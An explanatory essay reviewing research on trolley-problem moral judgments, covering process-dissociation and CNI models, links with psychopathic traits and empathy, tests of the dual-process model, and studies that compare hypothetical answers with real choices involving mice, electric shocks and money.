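Researchers call the usual stories *incongruent* because concern for outcomes favours causing the harm, while aversion to harm favours refusing. Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five workers is one example. In a *congruent* story, such as pushing him off to save five empty handcarts, both motives favour refusing.

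The method treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability U, concern for outcomes decides. The respondent rejects the harm in a congruent story and accepts it in an incongruent one.
2. If concern for outcomes doesn't decide, aversion to harm does so with probability D. The respondent then rejects the harm in either kind of story.
3. If neither decides, the respondent accepts the harm.

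A respondent can therefore reject a congruent harm for either reason, but can reject an incongruent harm only out of aversion:

p(unacceptable | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

p(unacceptable | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

The vertical bar means "given", so the first line is the chance of rejecting the harm given a congruent story. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U leaves D:

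U = p(unacceptable | congruent) − p(unacceptable | incongruent)

D = p(unacceptable | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Here are four invented people.

| Person | Rejects congruent harms | Rejects incongruent harms | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Clara | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| David | 40% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Anna cares more about outcomes than Ben and is also more averse to harm. In ordinary dilemmas these two tendencies cancel out, so both reject half of the usual sacrifices and would look identical in an ordinary trolley study. Clara and David both accept 70% of the usual sacrifices, so both would count as utilitarian in a trolley study. But Clara refuses nearly all harms that do little good, while David accepts most of them.

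Estimates for a single person are rough. With ten stories of each kind, Anna and Ben would differ in only two answers. A more serious problem is that harming somebody in these stories always requires acting. Someone who refuses to act in every story because they hate getting involved gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same as someone who refuses because they can't bear to harm anyone.

### What the CNI model adds

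The CNI model addresses this problem by adding stories in which the respondent must act to protect someone. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates the model with a story about a hospital director whose patient, a foreign student, has a rare virus and a weak immune system.

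In two versions, the director can give the student a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director can save her life by sending her home from quarantine for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus either kills children and old people or only causes bad stomach cramps.

As in process dissociation, the model works in steps. With probability C, the respondent chooses based on the consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the respondent follows the norm, which means not killing the student in the drug versions and saving her in the quarantine versions. If neither determines the answer, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. These steps give the chance of acting in each version.

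| Possible action | Danger to others | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Give the lethal drug | Deadly virus | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Give the lethal drug | Stomach cramps | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Send her home for treatment | Stomach cramps | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Send her home for treatment | Deadly virus | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Suppose a group acts in 47%, 17%, 75% and 45% of cases, in the order of the table. Subtracting the second row from the first gives C = 0.30. Subtracting the second row from the fourth gives 0.28, which equals (1 − C)N, so N = 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. The second row then gives I ≈ 0.60.

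The model has only three unknowns to account for four percentages, so it can also fail to fit the data. Subtracting the fourth row from the third has to give the same C as subtracting the second from the first, and here it does (75% − 45% = 30%). The model wouldn't fit a group that weighed consequences heavily when harming somebody but ignored them when saving somebody. Real data never match perfectly, so researchers find the closest values and check how large the remaining errors are. Gawronski and Ng report an adequate fit in all but a few studies.

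An ordinary trolley problem corresponds to the first row alone. People are more likely to act in that row if C is higher, or if N or I is lower. For example, a callous group with a C of 0.20, an N of 0.10 and an I of 0.50 would make the sacrifice in 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 56%, of cases. The first group would do so in only 47%, even though consequences matter more to them than to the callous group.

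### What the models find in callous people

Callous people do show this pattern. Conway describes the process dissociation result in words, saying that people with more antisocial traits have a lower D and a lower U, though the drop in U is smaller. For the CNI model, Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and calculated average correlations for several traits.

| Trait | Consequences (C) | Norms (N) | Inaction (I) |
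|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Instrumental harm (Oxford scale) | no reliable link | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| Impartial beneficence (Oxford scale) | no reliable link | no reliable link | −0.14 |

Psychopathic traits are much more closely linked to disregard for norms than to utilitarian answers in trolley problems. Their correlation with regard for norms is −0.45, which corresponds to about 20% of the variation, while their correlation with utilitarian answers is 0.16, which corresponds to about 3%. People who endorse instrumental harm on the Oxford scale show a very similar pattern. They are more willing to break norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

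Gawronski and Ng report that the links appear both when researchers ask what is acceptable and when they ask what people would do, which suggests that callous people differ in their moral judgments as well as their choices. People asked what they would do generally pay less attention to norms, but are more inclined to do nothing, than people asked what is acceptable. In a trolley problem, these two differences have opposite effects on people's answers, which may be why studies comparing the two questions have found inconsistent results.

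In one study, American online workers said either what they themselves found acceptable or what society would. If callous people understood the rules perfectly and just ignored them, their answers about society should match everyone else's. But where norms were concerned, their answers to both questions differed from other people's, so callous people seem to have both looser standards and a somewhat different idea of what others condemn.

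Callousness and manipulativeness seem to matter more than impulsivity. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* measured four components of psychopathy in 443 people. The emotional component (callousness and lack of remorse) and the interpersonal one (lying and manipulation) explained more of the weaker sensitivity to norms than irresponsibility, impulsivity and delinquency did. Tassy and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's choices.

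This helps explain why borderline traits don't have the same effect, since they overlap with psychopathic traits largely in impulsivity. The evidence from offenders is less clear. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, 60 men in German prisons and secure hospitals answered dilemmas and, in some conditions, looked at faces showing emotion. The four components predicted different changes in their answers, depending on whether the task made them think about the victim's feelings.

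### Could careless answers produce the same pattern?

Someone who answers at random chooses to act in half of all cases, whatever the story. The CNI model then gives C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.5, and process dissociation gives U = 0. If people with more psychopathic traits also take surveys less seriously, carelessness alone would make them look less sensitive to both consequences and norms. It would also lower their I if careful respondents lean towards inaction.

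Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the link with norms, which is too strong and too consistent. Carelessness should also go with irresponsibility at least as much as with callousness, but callousness mattered more. The link with consequences is less certain. Studies repeatedly found it among American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but several studies of Chinese students, Polish volunteers and people on another survey site did not. "Callous people are no more utilitarian than others" is therefore a safer conclusion than "callous people are less utilitarian".

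Critics have also found that participants often disagree with how researchers classify the stories. For example, a respondent may refuse the lethal drug because she thinks a strict quarantine would contain the virus just as well. She would be choosing what she believes is the best outcome, but the model would count her answer as insensitivity to consequences.

Gawronski and Ng reply that C, N and I describe patterns of answers without specifying the thinking behind them. Someone's answers can conform to a rule even if they never think of the rule. This is a fair defence, but it limits what the model can show. If C doesn't measure thoughts about costs and benefits, a low C can't show that a person doesn't care about the greater good. To show that, researchers would have to ask respondents what they expect each option to cause, and score their choices against those expectations.

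The I scores are less reliable than the C and N scores. When American workers took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N but only 0.41 for I. Weak links with I may therefore partly reflect poor measurement.

### What empathic concern is linked to

Compassionate people are more averse to harm, but they aren't clearly less concerned about outcomes. The Liège meta-analysis pooled 11 process-dissociation results and found an average correlation of 0.28 between empathic concern and D (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.32), with unusually little variation between studies. The average correlation with U was 0.05, and its interval (−0.004 to 0.11) just includes zero.

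Affective empathy is more strongly linked to D than to ordinary trolley answers, as one would expect if those answers mix two tendencies and compassion is related to only one of them. A compassionate person who refuses to push the man therefore need not care any less about the five workers.

In four American studies with the CNI model, people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to norms, but empathic concern had no reliable link to sensitivity to consequences or a general preference for inaction. Process dissociation can't show this pattern. A person who only felt queasy about doing harm would avoid acting in every version of the hospital story. But people with more empathic concern are also more inclined to act when the student needs rescuing, even when sending her home endangers others. They seem to favor the person in front of them, whether that requires acting or not.

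This fits what Batson found when participants moved a seriously ill child up a waiting list. In the CNI stories, too, one person has a name or a role and a definite fate, while the people who might catch the virus are an anonymous group. A version that described the group as vividly as it described the student would show whether compassionate people follow norms for their own sake or respond to whoever they can picture.

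### Do some people make the sacrifice for the greater good?

In a 2018 reply to Kahane and colleagues, Conway and his co-authors argued that some people do make the sacrifice out of concern for outcomes, but that answers to ordinary dilemmas don't distinguish them from people who don't mind the harm.

His main evidence is that people who care a lot about being moral, or who hate to see others suffer, score higher on both U and D. Like Anna, they feel pulled both ways, so their answers to ordinary trolley problems look unremarkable. Using the CNI model, Gawronski and Ng similarly report that people who see being moral as an important part of who they are pay more attention to both consequences and norms.

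When philosophers who hold outcome-based theories accept the sacrifice, their answer at least fits a view they hold for other reasons. But they know these cases well and may give the answer their theory requires.

Conway goes too far when he writes that people high in psychopathy leap at the chance to harm somebody for the flimsiest reason. The correlations describe modest differences among ordinary students and online workers, most of whom are nowhere near a clinical level of psychopathy. He argues more carefully that when a hospital overwhelmed by Covid patients has to choose whom to treat, an administrator who cares about both avoiding harm and saving the most lives may reach the same decision as one who cares about neither, but most people would rather trust the first to make it.

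The dispute with Kahane is narrower than it first appears, because U and C measure whether people's answers change when the harm would do more good or less, whereas Kahane is asking about equal concern for everyone. Someone can weigh five lives against one conscientiously and still give nothing to charity. The CNI results show no link between C and impartial beneficence, which suggests that people often have one without the other.

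Gawronski and Ng interpret that missing link differently, suggesting that people's stated beliefs often fail to guide their choices. They add that impartial beneficence does matter in dilemmas, because people who score higher on it are less inclined towards inaction. But this association is weak, and it concerns a readiness to act whether or not acting does more good than harm. It gives little reason to think that people who accept a sacrifice in a trolley problem are expressing equal concern for everyone.

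## Is it emotion against reasoning, and does the person matter more than the situation?

Studies of empathy and callousness test the dual-process model only indirectly, because people who differ in one trait usually differ in others too. Experiments can test it more directly. If reasoning leads people to accept a sacrifice, they should accept it more often when experimenters help them think and less often when experimenters distract or rush them. If emotion leads people to refuse, those who feel worst about the sacrifice should refuse most often.

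### Does more thinking lead to more sacrifices?

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used four techniques. Some made people memorise dots or letters while they judged a dilemma (cognitive load), and some tested people who were already tired, stressed or short of sleep (ego depletion). Others told people to think carefully, or first gave them puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong (induction). The rest set a time limit or made people wait before answering (time restriction).

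Rehren measured the effects as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. A positive *g* means people who could think more accepted more sacrifices, as the model predicts.

| Studies or method | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Several techniques combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
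| Successful check that the technique worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Process dissociation (effect on U) | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| All published studies, corrected for missing results (trim-and-fill) | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All published studies, corrected for missing results (PET-PEESE) | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

An effect of 0.06 is tiny. If half the people with less opportunity to think accept a sacrifice, about 52% of those with more opportunity would accept it. At the top of the interval, 0.12, the figure would still be only about 55%.

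The true effect may be smaller still. Almost no small published studies contradict the model, which suggests that many such studies went unpublished. The two corrections adjust for this in different ways, and both eliminate the effect. The second tends to overcorrect, so its negative estimate is better read as no effect than as evidence that thinking makes people refuse.

The effect was no larger in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, which Greene and his colleagues have argued are the only fair test of the model. It was also no larger when experimenters combined techniques, even though combining them should have changed people's thinking the most.

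Rehren left out studies that asked people what they would do. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, Del Popolo Cristaldi et al. (2024) asked 53 Italian students that question about 60 dilemmas. Everyone could read the background without a time limit. One group then had eight seconds to read about the proposed killing and answer yes or no, while the other had no limit. Reading alone takes about six and a half seconds, so the first group had roughly a second and a half to decide.

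The rushed students took a little over half as long to answer as the other group but made almost the same choices. In dilemmas like the switch case, 71% of their answers favoured the sacrifice, compared with 68% in the other group. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, both groups favoured it 22% of the time. With so few students, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it adds little to Rehren's result beyond extending it to choices.

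The students also filled in a questionnaire on impulsivity, one of the main borderline traits. Those who reported more racing and intrusive thoughts took longer to answer when they had no time limit, but impulsivity did not predict what they chose. Students who responded more strongly to rewards chose the sacrifice more often, with odds about 20% higher for each point on the scale. Del Popolo Cristaldi et al. suggest that saving more people felt rewarding to these students.

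### Strong feelings that predict little

The other half of the model concerns emotion. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, began with a flaw in the set of dilemmas that Greene's group introduced and many researchers reused. The personal dilemmas involved cutting off a man's head or smothering a baby, while the impersonal ones included voting for an environmental policy. Readers rated the personal dilemmas as more harmful and more graphic, so people might have reacted to the gore, whether or not the harm was up close.

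Horne and Powell created eight pairs of better-matched stories. In one pair, a fire on a space station will kill the crew unless someone vents the air from a module. In the first version, an astronaut is stuck in the doorway, and someone has to push him back inside. In the second, he is still on his way out, and someone can seal the door with a switch. In the main experiment, 616 Americans recruited online rated their emotions, read one story, rated their emotions again and then judged the act.

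The stories upset people a great deal, but how upset they became barely predicted their judgement. The overall increase in negative emotion correlated at −0.03 with approval of the sacrifice, and the increase in guilt at practically zero. The correlation for anger and disgust was slightly stronger, at −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

People still approved less of the personal sacrifices, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Under the model, stronger emotion explains this gap, but anger and disgust accounted for only about 4% of it.

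The measurements may explain part of the weakness. Each person judged just one story, and some reactions may be too brief or faint for people to report. Asking people to rate their feelings may also have made them discount those feelings when they judged. A general rating of distress also doesn't separate feeling for the victim from feeling for the people in danger.

Participants in the Italian time-pressure study rated dilemmas like the switch case as slightly more unpleasant than dilemmas like the footbridge case, which is another result that fits the model poorly. They may have felt worse because they chose to kill somebody more often in the switch-like dilemmas, in which case the feeling followed from the choice.

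### Curious people and polite people

*Personality and moral judgment* (Smillie, Katic and Laham, 2020) tested both halves of the model with the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The study split each trait into two narrower ones, dividing agreeableness, for example, into compassion and politeness (respect for rules and other people's rights). Compassion and politeness have a correlation of about 0.50, so a study that measures only compassion may pick up the effects of politeness.

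In the first study, 562 Americans said whether acts such as lying, breaking a promise or killing could be right if they did more good than harm. In the second, 254 Australian students answered the process-dissociation dilemmas, which give separate scores for concern for outcomes (U) and aversion to harm (D). The researchers tested what each narrow trait predicted while holding the other nine constant.

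Intellect, here meaning curiosity about ideas and enjoyment of complex problems, predicted more concern for outcomes in both studies. In the second, it accounted for 7% of the variation in U that no other trait explained. Politeness predicted aversion to harm and accounted for 4% of the variation in D. Neither compassion nor neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable) had a reliable link of its own in either study.

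The result for intellect fits the dual-process model but is hard to reconcile with Rehren's. If curious people accept more sacrifices because they reason more, making other people reason more should have a similar effect. Perhaps curious people have thought about such questions for years, and a minute of careful thinking can't have the same effect. They may also read more closely, which would raise their U, since careless answers lower it.

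The result for politeness suggests that many people refuse because they respect a rule, whether or not they feel much for the victim. This agrees with the CNI studies, in which callous people stood out mainly for disregarding norms. Politeness may also explain some of the link between empathic concern and aversion to harm. But the student sample could not reliably detect traits that added less than about 7% to the explained variation, so compassion may still have a small effect of its own.

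### What can defenders of the model reply?

Defenders can question whether the experiments changed people's reasoning. Nearly half of the results that Rehren pooled came from studies that did not check this. The usual check compares response times, but people can take longer without weighing the outcomes more carefully. In studies where a check succeeded, the effect was in the predicted direction and just reached statistical significance.

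Rehren answers that these studies did not differ reliably from the rest, and that experiments which failed to change people's reasoning can't support the model either. The second point is serious because the model's defenders have long cited these same experiments as evidence.

Defenders have a better reply on emotion. Horne and Powell measured how people felt after reading a story, but people may decide by imagining how they would feel after each option. In *Will I Regret It?* (2016), Pletti, Lotto and colleagues had 51 people in Italy make choices in up to 60 dilemmas. After each choice, participants rated their guilt, shame, disgust, anger and regret, then did the same for the option they had rejected.

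People tended to choose the option they felt less bad about. The odds of choosing the sacrifice were about 26% lower for each point by which guilt about the sacrifice exceeded guilt about refusing. This difference predicts choices much better than overall distress does, and it can explain why a very upset person might still choose either option.

Even so, emotion did not explain most of the difference between the two kinds of dilemma. The odds of choosing the sacrifice were about 16 times higher in dilemmas like the switch case than in the other kind, and still about 10 times higher after Pletti and colleagues accounted for all six emotion ratings. Participants rated their feelings after choosing, so they may have reported more guilt about the rejected option to justify their choice.

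Defenders of the model can also cite *Why People with More Emotion Regulation Difficulties Made a More Deontological Judgment*, because the model predicts the result in its title. That result would also support the original Liège hypothesis, since trouble managing emotions is central to borderline traits. However, among the 78 Italians studied by Alfeo and colleagues, people with more changeable moods refused the sacrifice less often.

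The evidence supports a looser model than Greene's, and "emotion against reasoning" is a poor summary of why people disagree about the footbridge. People respond both to how much good a sacrifice would do and to how much they object to the act, and process dissociation shows that these two tendencies vary separately. Experiments provide hardly any support for the idea that responding to the good done depends on slow, effortful reasoning. Objecting to the act probably depends partly on feeling, given the results for callousness and guilt, but also on respect for rules.

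### Which features of the situation matter most?

If neither feelings nor extra thinking time explains much, the details of the story may explain more. Klenk reviewed 53 articles on situational factors in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (2021). In the review, a factor is situational if it affects the answer, is not a lasting feature of the respondent, and does not change which option is utilitarian. Examples include the wording and order of the stories, the respondent's stress or blood alcohol, and the respondent's place in the story. The results section gives 36 such factors, but the methods section gives 32 and the main table lists 35.

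The table below shows the six largest effects and, for comparison, the effect of being the person who would be sacrificed.

| Factor | Accepting the sacrifice | Size (*g*) | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intuitiveness" of the dilemma | more often | 2.12 | 1 | 16 |
| Higher serotonin | less often | 1.79 | 1 | 24 |
| Personal force, such as a push | less often | 1.27 | 4 | 663 |
| Causal role of the person sacrificed | more often | 0.83 | 2 | 179 |
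| Avoidable harm | less often | 0.75 | 1 | 113 |
| Respondent is among those in danger | more often | 0.72 | 1 | 120 |
| Respondent is the one sacrificed | less often | 0.11 | 1 | 122 |

The top two effects come from a combined total of 40 people, so only the figure for personal force is based on much data. The last two rows resemble the results for the dying patients and the new patient in the Liège transplant story.

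Klenk also reports an average effect of 0.36 across all the factors and concludes that the evidence supports the dual-process model. For cognitive load and time pressure, the review's averages are 0.34 and 0.35 in the predicted direction, while Rehren found almost no effect. The difference is probably due to their methods.

Klenk searched only peer-reviewed articles, found clear signs of publication bias, and noted that an overwhelming majority of the reported effects were significant. The rule for removing outliers makes the bias worse because it excludes any study whose whole confidence interval lies below the interval for the average. A large, precise study that finds no effect would be excluded, while a study of 16 people with an enormous effect can stay because its interval is so wide.

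The overall average also seems to ignore whether a factor raises or lowers acceptance, since otherwise the two kinds of effect would partly cancel out. Averaged this way, even factors with no real influence would produce a positive number. So we can't use 0.36 to judge how strongly a typical detail affects people's answers.

The individual factors are also too easy to fit to the model. Drunk people accepted more sacrifices, and the review classes alcohol as a factor that weakens the emotional reaction. But drinking also impairs careful reasoning, so one might have expected them to accept fewer. The review's text also lists extra time among the factors that increase acceptance, as the model predicts, but its table records a decrease.

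### Putting a role and a trait on one scale

Nasello and colleagues concluded from their 2023 study that context matters more than personality. In the layoff story, 92% of respondents favoured the group as the boss and 54% did as the spokesperson. We can check the conclusion by estimating how far one standard deviation of each trait would move that 54%, and comparing the result with the 38-point gap between the two roles.

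The starting odds are 54/46, or 1.17. For borderline traits, the published odds ratio per point compounds to 0.80 over one standard deviation:

- 1.17 × 0.80 = 0.94
- 0.94 / 1.94 = 48%

For affective empathy, the corresponding odds ratio is 1.31:

- 1.17 × 1.31 = 1.54
- 1.54 / 2.54 = 61%

Converting the two ratios into averages over people, as for the earlier tables, changes the results to 49% and 60%. Both figures are approximate, because the confidence interval for borderline traits alone gives a range of about 44% to 53%, and the calculation assumes that each trait has the same effect in every role.

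The next table uses the converted ratios. Its last column gives the size of each change in roughly the same units as *g*, calculated by multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55 and dropping the sign.

| Change | Group-oriented decisions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From boss to spokesperson | 92% to 54% | 1.26 |
| Spokesperson with one standard deviation more borderline traits | 54% to 49% | 0.12 |
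| Spokesperson with one standard deviation more affective empathy | 54% to 60% | 0.14 |
| From boss to one of the five | 92% to 94% | 0.17 |

Moving from boss to spokesperson has about nine times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in affective empathy and about ten times that of the same difference in borderline traits. The effect of this move is about as large as Klenk's figure for personal force.

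This comparison slightly understates the traits' effect, because it compares a complete change of role with a modest difference between people. Statisticians often compare a switch between two equally common conditions with a difference of two standard deviations in a trait. Going from one standard deviation below average to one above shifts the spokesperson's choice by about 10 percentage points for borderline traits and 13 for affective empathy. The change of role shifts it by 38 points, still three to four times as much.

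### Does context outweigh personality?

Nasello and colleagues are right about these two traits and these two roles. But the size of the effect of context depends on which contexts are compared, and they chose roles that would differ sharply. The spokesperson is the only character who loses his job if the group wins. If they had compared only the boss with one of the five employees, role would have had about as small an effect as one standard deviation of empathy.

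Their sample also limited how much of the variation in choices personality could explain, because they excluded people with a psychiatric history and few participants had marked borderline traits. Those traits would vary more in a sample with many patients and could then explain more of the variation, even if each point on the inventory had the same effect.

Empathy and borderline traits are also only a small part of how people differ. In the transplant story, the model's fit statistics imply that participants varied a great deal in how readily they favoured the group, beyond what role, empathy and borderline traits explained. Someone one standard deviation above average in this readiness would have about seven times the average person's odds of choosing the operation. The largest effect of role in that story, between the surgeon and one of the dying patients, was an odds ratio of about 3.

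In the transplant story, the person seems to matter more than the role, though the questionnaires did not capture what makes people differ. It could be religious belief, a firm rule against killing or distrust of surgeons. Some of the difference may also come from a wish to answer consistently across roles. In the layoff story, the same calculation gives an odds ratio of 1.8 for people and 11.3 for roles, so the role clearly matters more there.

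Measurement error also makes the effect of personality look smaller than it is. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, and a single dilemma is a very noisy measure of how someone tends to decide. In the study of emotion regulation, four dilemmas together had a reliability of 0.70, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. By a standard formula, the reliability of just one would be 0.70 / (4 − 3 × 0.70), or about 0.37, and that of twenty would be about 0.92. Roles don't have this problem, because experimenters know exactly which role each respondent is playing.

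When participants took the role of the spokesperson, affective empathy correlated at 0.15 with their choice. If those reliabilities carried over, its correlation with a person's average choice over twenty similar stories would be about 0.24. The stories would have to be similar because empathy was linked to opposite choices in the layoff and transplant stories, so averaging over both would make empathy look irrelevant.

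## Do people do what they say they would do?

Almost all the evidence comes from people who imagined making a choice. Their answers had no real consequences, whether they chose to give up the spokesperson's job or push the man off the footbridge. A trait that predicts such answers may not predict what people do when someone could really get hurt. A few researchers have tested this with mice, human volunteers and money.

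### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave Belgian students a choice that seemed to have real victims. In a lab, each student saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine didn't actually shock any mice, as the students learned straight afterwards.

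Altogether, 192 students made this choice. One or two weeks earlier, they had rated the sacrifice in ten trolley-style dilemmas from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). One dilemma, according to BPS's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, involved pushing a man through a locked window to his death during a fire. The students had also filled in questionnaires on empathy, psychopathic traits, how important being moral was to them, and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

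Of the students who only imagined the experiment, 34% said they would not press the button, while only 16% of participants in the lab did not press it (p = .017). The dual-process model suggests that more people would hold back in the lab, since real mice should provoke a stronger emotional reaction than imaginary ones.

The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice (odds ratio 2.14, p = .030) but not the real one (1.35, p = .41). None of the traits predicted the real choice either. Yet the ratings correlated with personality in the usual way, at 0.24 with psychopathic traits and −0.14 with empathic concern. When facing the real choice, students who had rated the sacrifices as more appropriate also pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. Empathy for animals was associated with more discomfort but not with a different choice.

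Psychopathic traits did not predict which students pressed the button, but this is not enough to support Bostyn and colleagues' conclusion that those who pressed it were genuinely concerned for the greater good. The students who imagined the experiment never filled in the trait questionnaires, so psychopathic traits might not have predicted their choices either. Only about 31 students in the lab refused to press the button, which leaves little variation for any trait to explain.

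### Did the answers really fail to predict behaviour?

Evans and Brandt (2019) tested whether the ratings predicted the imagined choice better than the real one, and found no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio for the real choice in the lab, which includes the odds ratio of 2.14 for the imagined choice.

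In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the study was too small to compare the two links. But they maintain that the lab group alone had a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one for the imagined choice. Their own results suggest a much lower figure:

- An odds ratio of 1.35 with a test statistic (*z*) of 0.83 implies a standard error of ln(1.35) / 0.83, or about 0.36.
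- The logarithm of 2.14 is 0.76, which is only about 2.1 standard errors from zero.
- A test would detect a true effect of that size about 56% of the time.

The 97% seems to come from treating 2.14 as the effect of one standard deviation in the ratings. The published errors fit better if 2.14 is the effect of one point on the five-point scale.

The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between the two ratings. This difference came close to significantly predicting the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, p = .077). Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting the ratings discards information, because someone who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as someone who finds neither appropriate. They also warn against relying on a result that misses the usual significance threshold. That warning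 is reasonable, but the result still makes it hard to claim that there is no link between the ratings and the real choice.

The two groups also differed in ways that could have weakened the link in the lab. The students who imagined the experiment answered right after rating the dilemmas, so they could easily stay consistent, while the others waited a week or two. The ratings were also moral judgements, while pressing the button was a choice. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that asking both groups how appropriate it was to shock the mouse would have given a sounder comparison.

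Even if the link is real, it might have little practical use. If the odds ratio of 1.35 applies to each point on the scale, about 87% of students whose ratings were one standard deviation above average would press the button, compared with 84% of all students. With an odds ratio of 2.14, about 90% would.

### Mice, mild shocks and disbelief

One objection is that people may not treat mice as they treat other people. Bostyn and colleagues reply that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and that students with more empathy for mice showed the same pattern of results. The shocks were also much less serious than death, which probably made it easier to accept moving one from five victims to a single victim. Neither objection explains why refusals fell from 34% in the imagined experiment to 16% in the real one, because both experiments involved the same mice and shocks. But the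 objections do limit how far we can generalize from the 84% who moved the real shock to dilemmas about human lives.

Most of the ten dilemmas involved harming somebody directly, as on the footbridge, while the mouse experiment resembled the switch case. This mismatch could weaken the link between ratings and behaviour. But the same mismatch applied to the imagined experiment, where the ratings did predict the choice.

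Disbelief is a more serious problem. Only 12 students said afterwards that they had been completely certain no mouse would be shocked, but on average students had been 55% certain. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students were very uncomfortable, with an average rating of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that students' scepticism made no difference to the results. But people can feel uncomfortable about a risk they think is probably fake. Disbelief might also have made students more willing to press the button, if they saw it as part of a test and not as a way of hurting an animal.

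### Shocking human volunteers

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mice and fake shocks of the earlier experiment with human recipients and real shocks. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful but safe electric shock or have a third person receive it instead.

In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes a study in which participants first answered imaginary dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they came to the lab and met three people with electrodes on their wrists. To spare two of them, a participant had to walk up to the third and press a button on that person's shoulder.

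This time, people's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did predict their real choices. The paper's abstract calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Even a modest connection contradicts the strongest reading of the mouse experiment, that such answers have no bearing on behaviour. Neither physical closeness to the recipients nor their gender had a significant effect. The result for closeness is surprising if people refuse mainly because direct, physical harm upsets them.

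Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. Two thirds could still have repeated their choice if one option was much more popular. If 79% of people chose it in each round, with the second choice independent of the first, about a third would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33).

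The human version has a weakness that the mouse version avoided, because the three people in the lab had agreed to take part. A trolley problem is about harming somebody who has not consented, and in 2018 Bostyn and colleagues had argued for this reason against using human victims, who would have to give informed consent. Participants may have been more willing to shock a volunteer than an unsuspecting stranger, just as the transplant case changes when the patient chooses the operation himself.

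### Money, and answers from four years earlier

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' money. Each of the 301 people recruited online had a $1 bonus. They saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading for up to five money bags, with up to five more on a side track, and chose whether to pull the lever. Dickinson then picked one scenario at random and carried out one person's choice, destroying the bonuses of the participants whose bags the trolley hit. The decision-maker's own bonus was always safe.

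The same people had answered six ordinary trolley dilemmas, with lives at stake, four to five years earlier. Dickinson classified people as utilitarian if they always chose the option with the smaller loss. Those who were utilitarian in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian with money (p = .003 in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a link in the predicted direction).

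But many of the scenarios involve no sacrifice. When five bags lie on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever saves five people's money at nobody's expense. Someone who fails to pull it has probably misunderstood the picture or stopped paying attention. In the scenarios with bags on both tracks, the earlier answers made only a 7-point difference, which could easily be chance (p = .058 one-tailed, or about .12 two-tailed).

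Two features of the study made it hard to find a link between people's past answers and their real sacrifices. About 87% of people chose the smaller loss in all six paid scenarios with an unequal sacrifice, so there was little disagreement to predict. The earlier study also included at most two dilemmas with an unequal sacrifice. The paper lists one with two people in danger on the main track and one on the side track, and it lists "5:0" twice, perhaps as a misprint for 5:1. In the appendix, Dickinson repeats the analysis with the Big Five traits added, but the table shows the same figure, 0.23, for every link with past answers, so it can't serve as a check.

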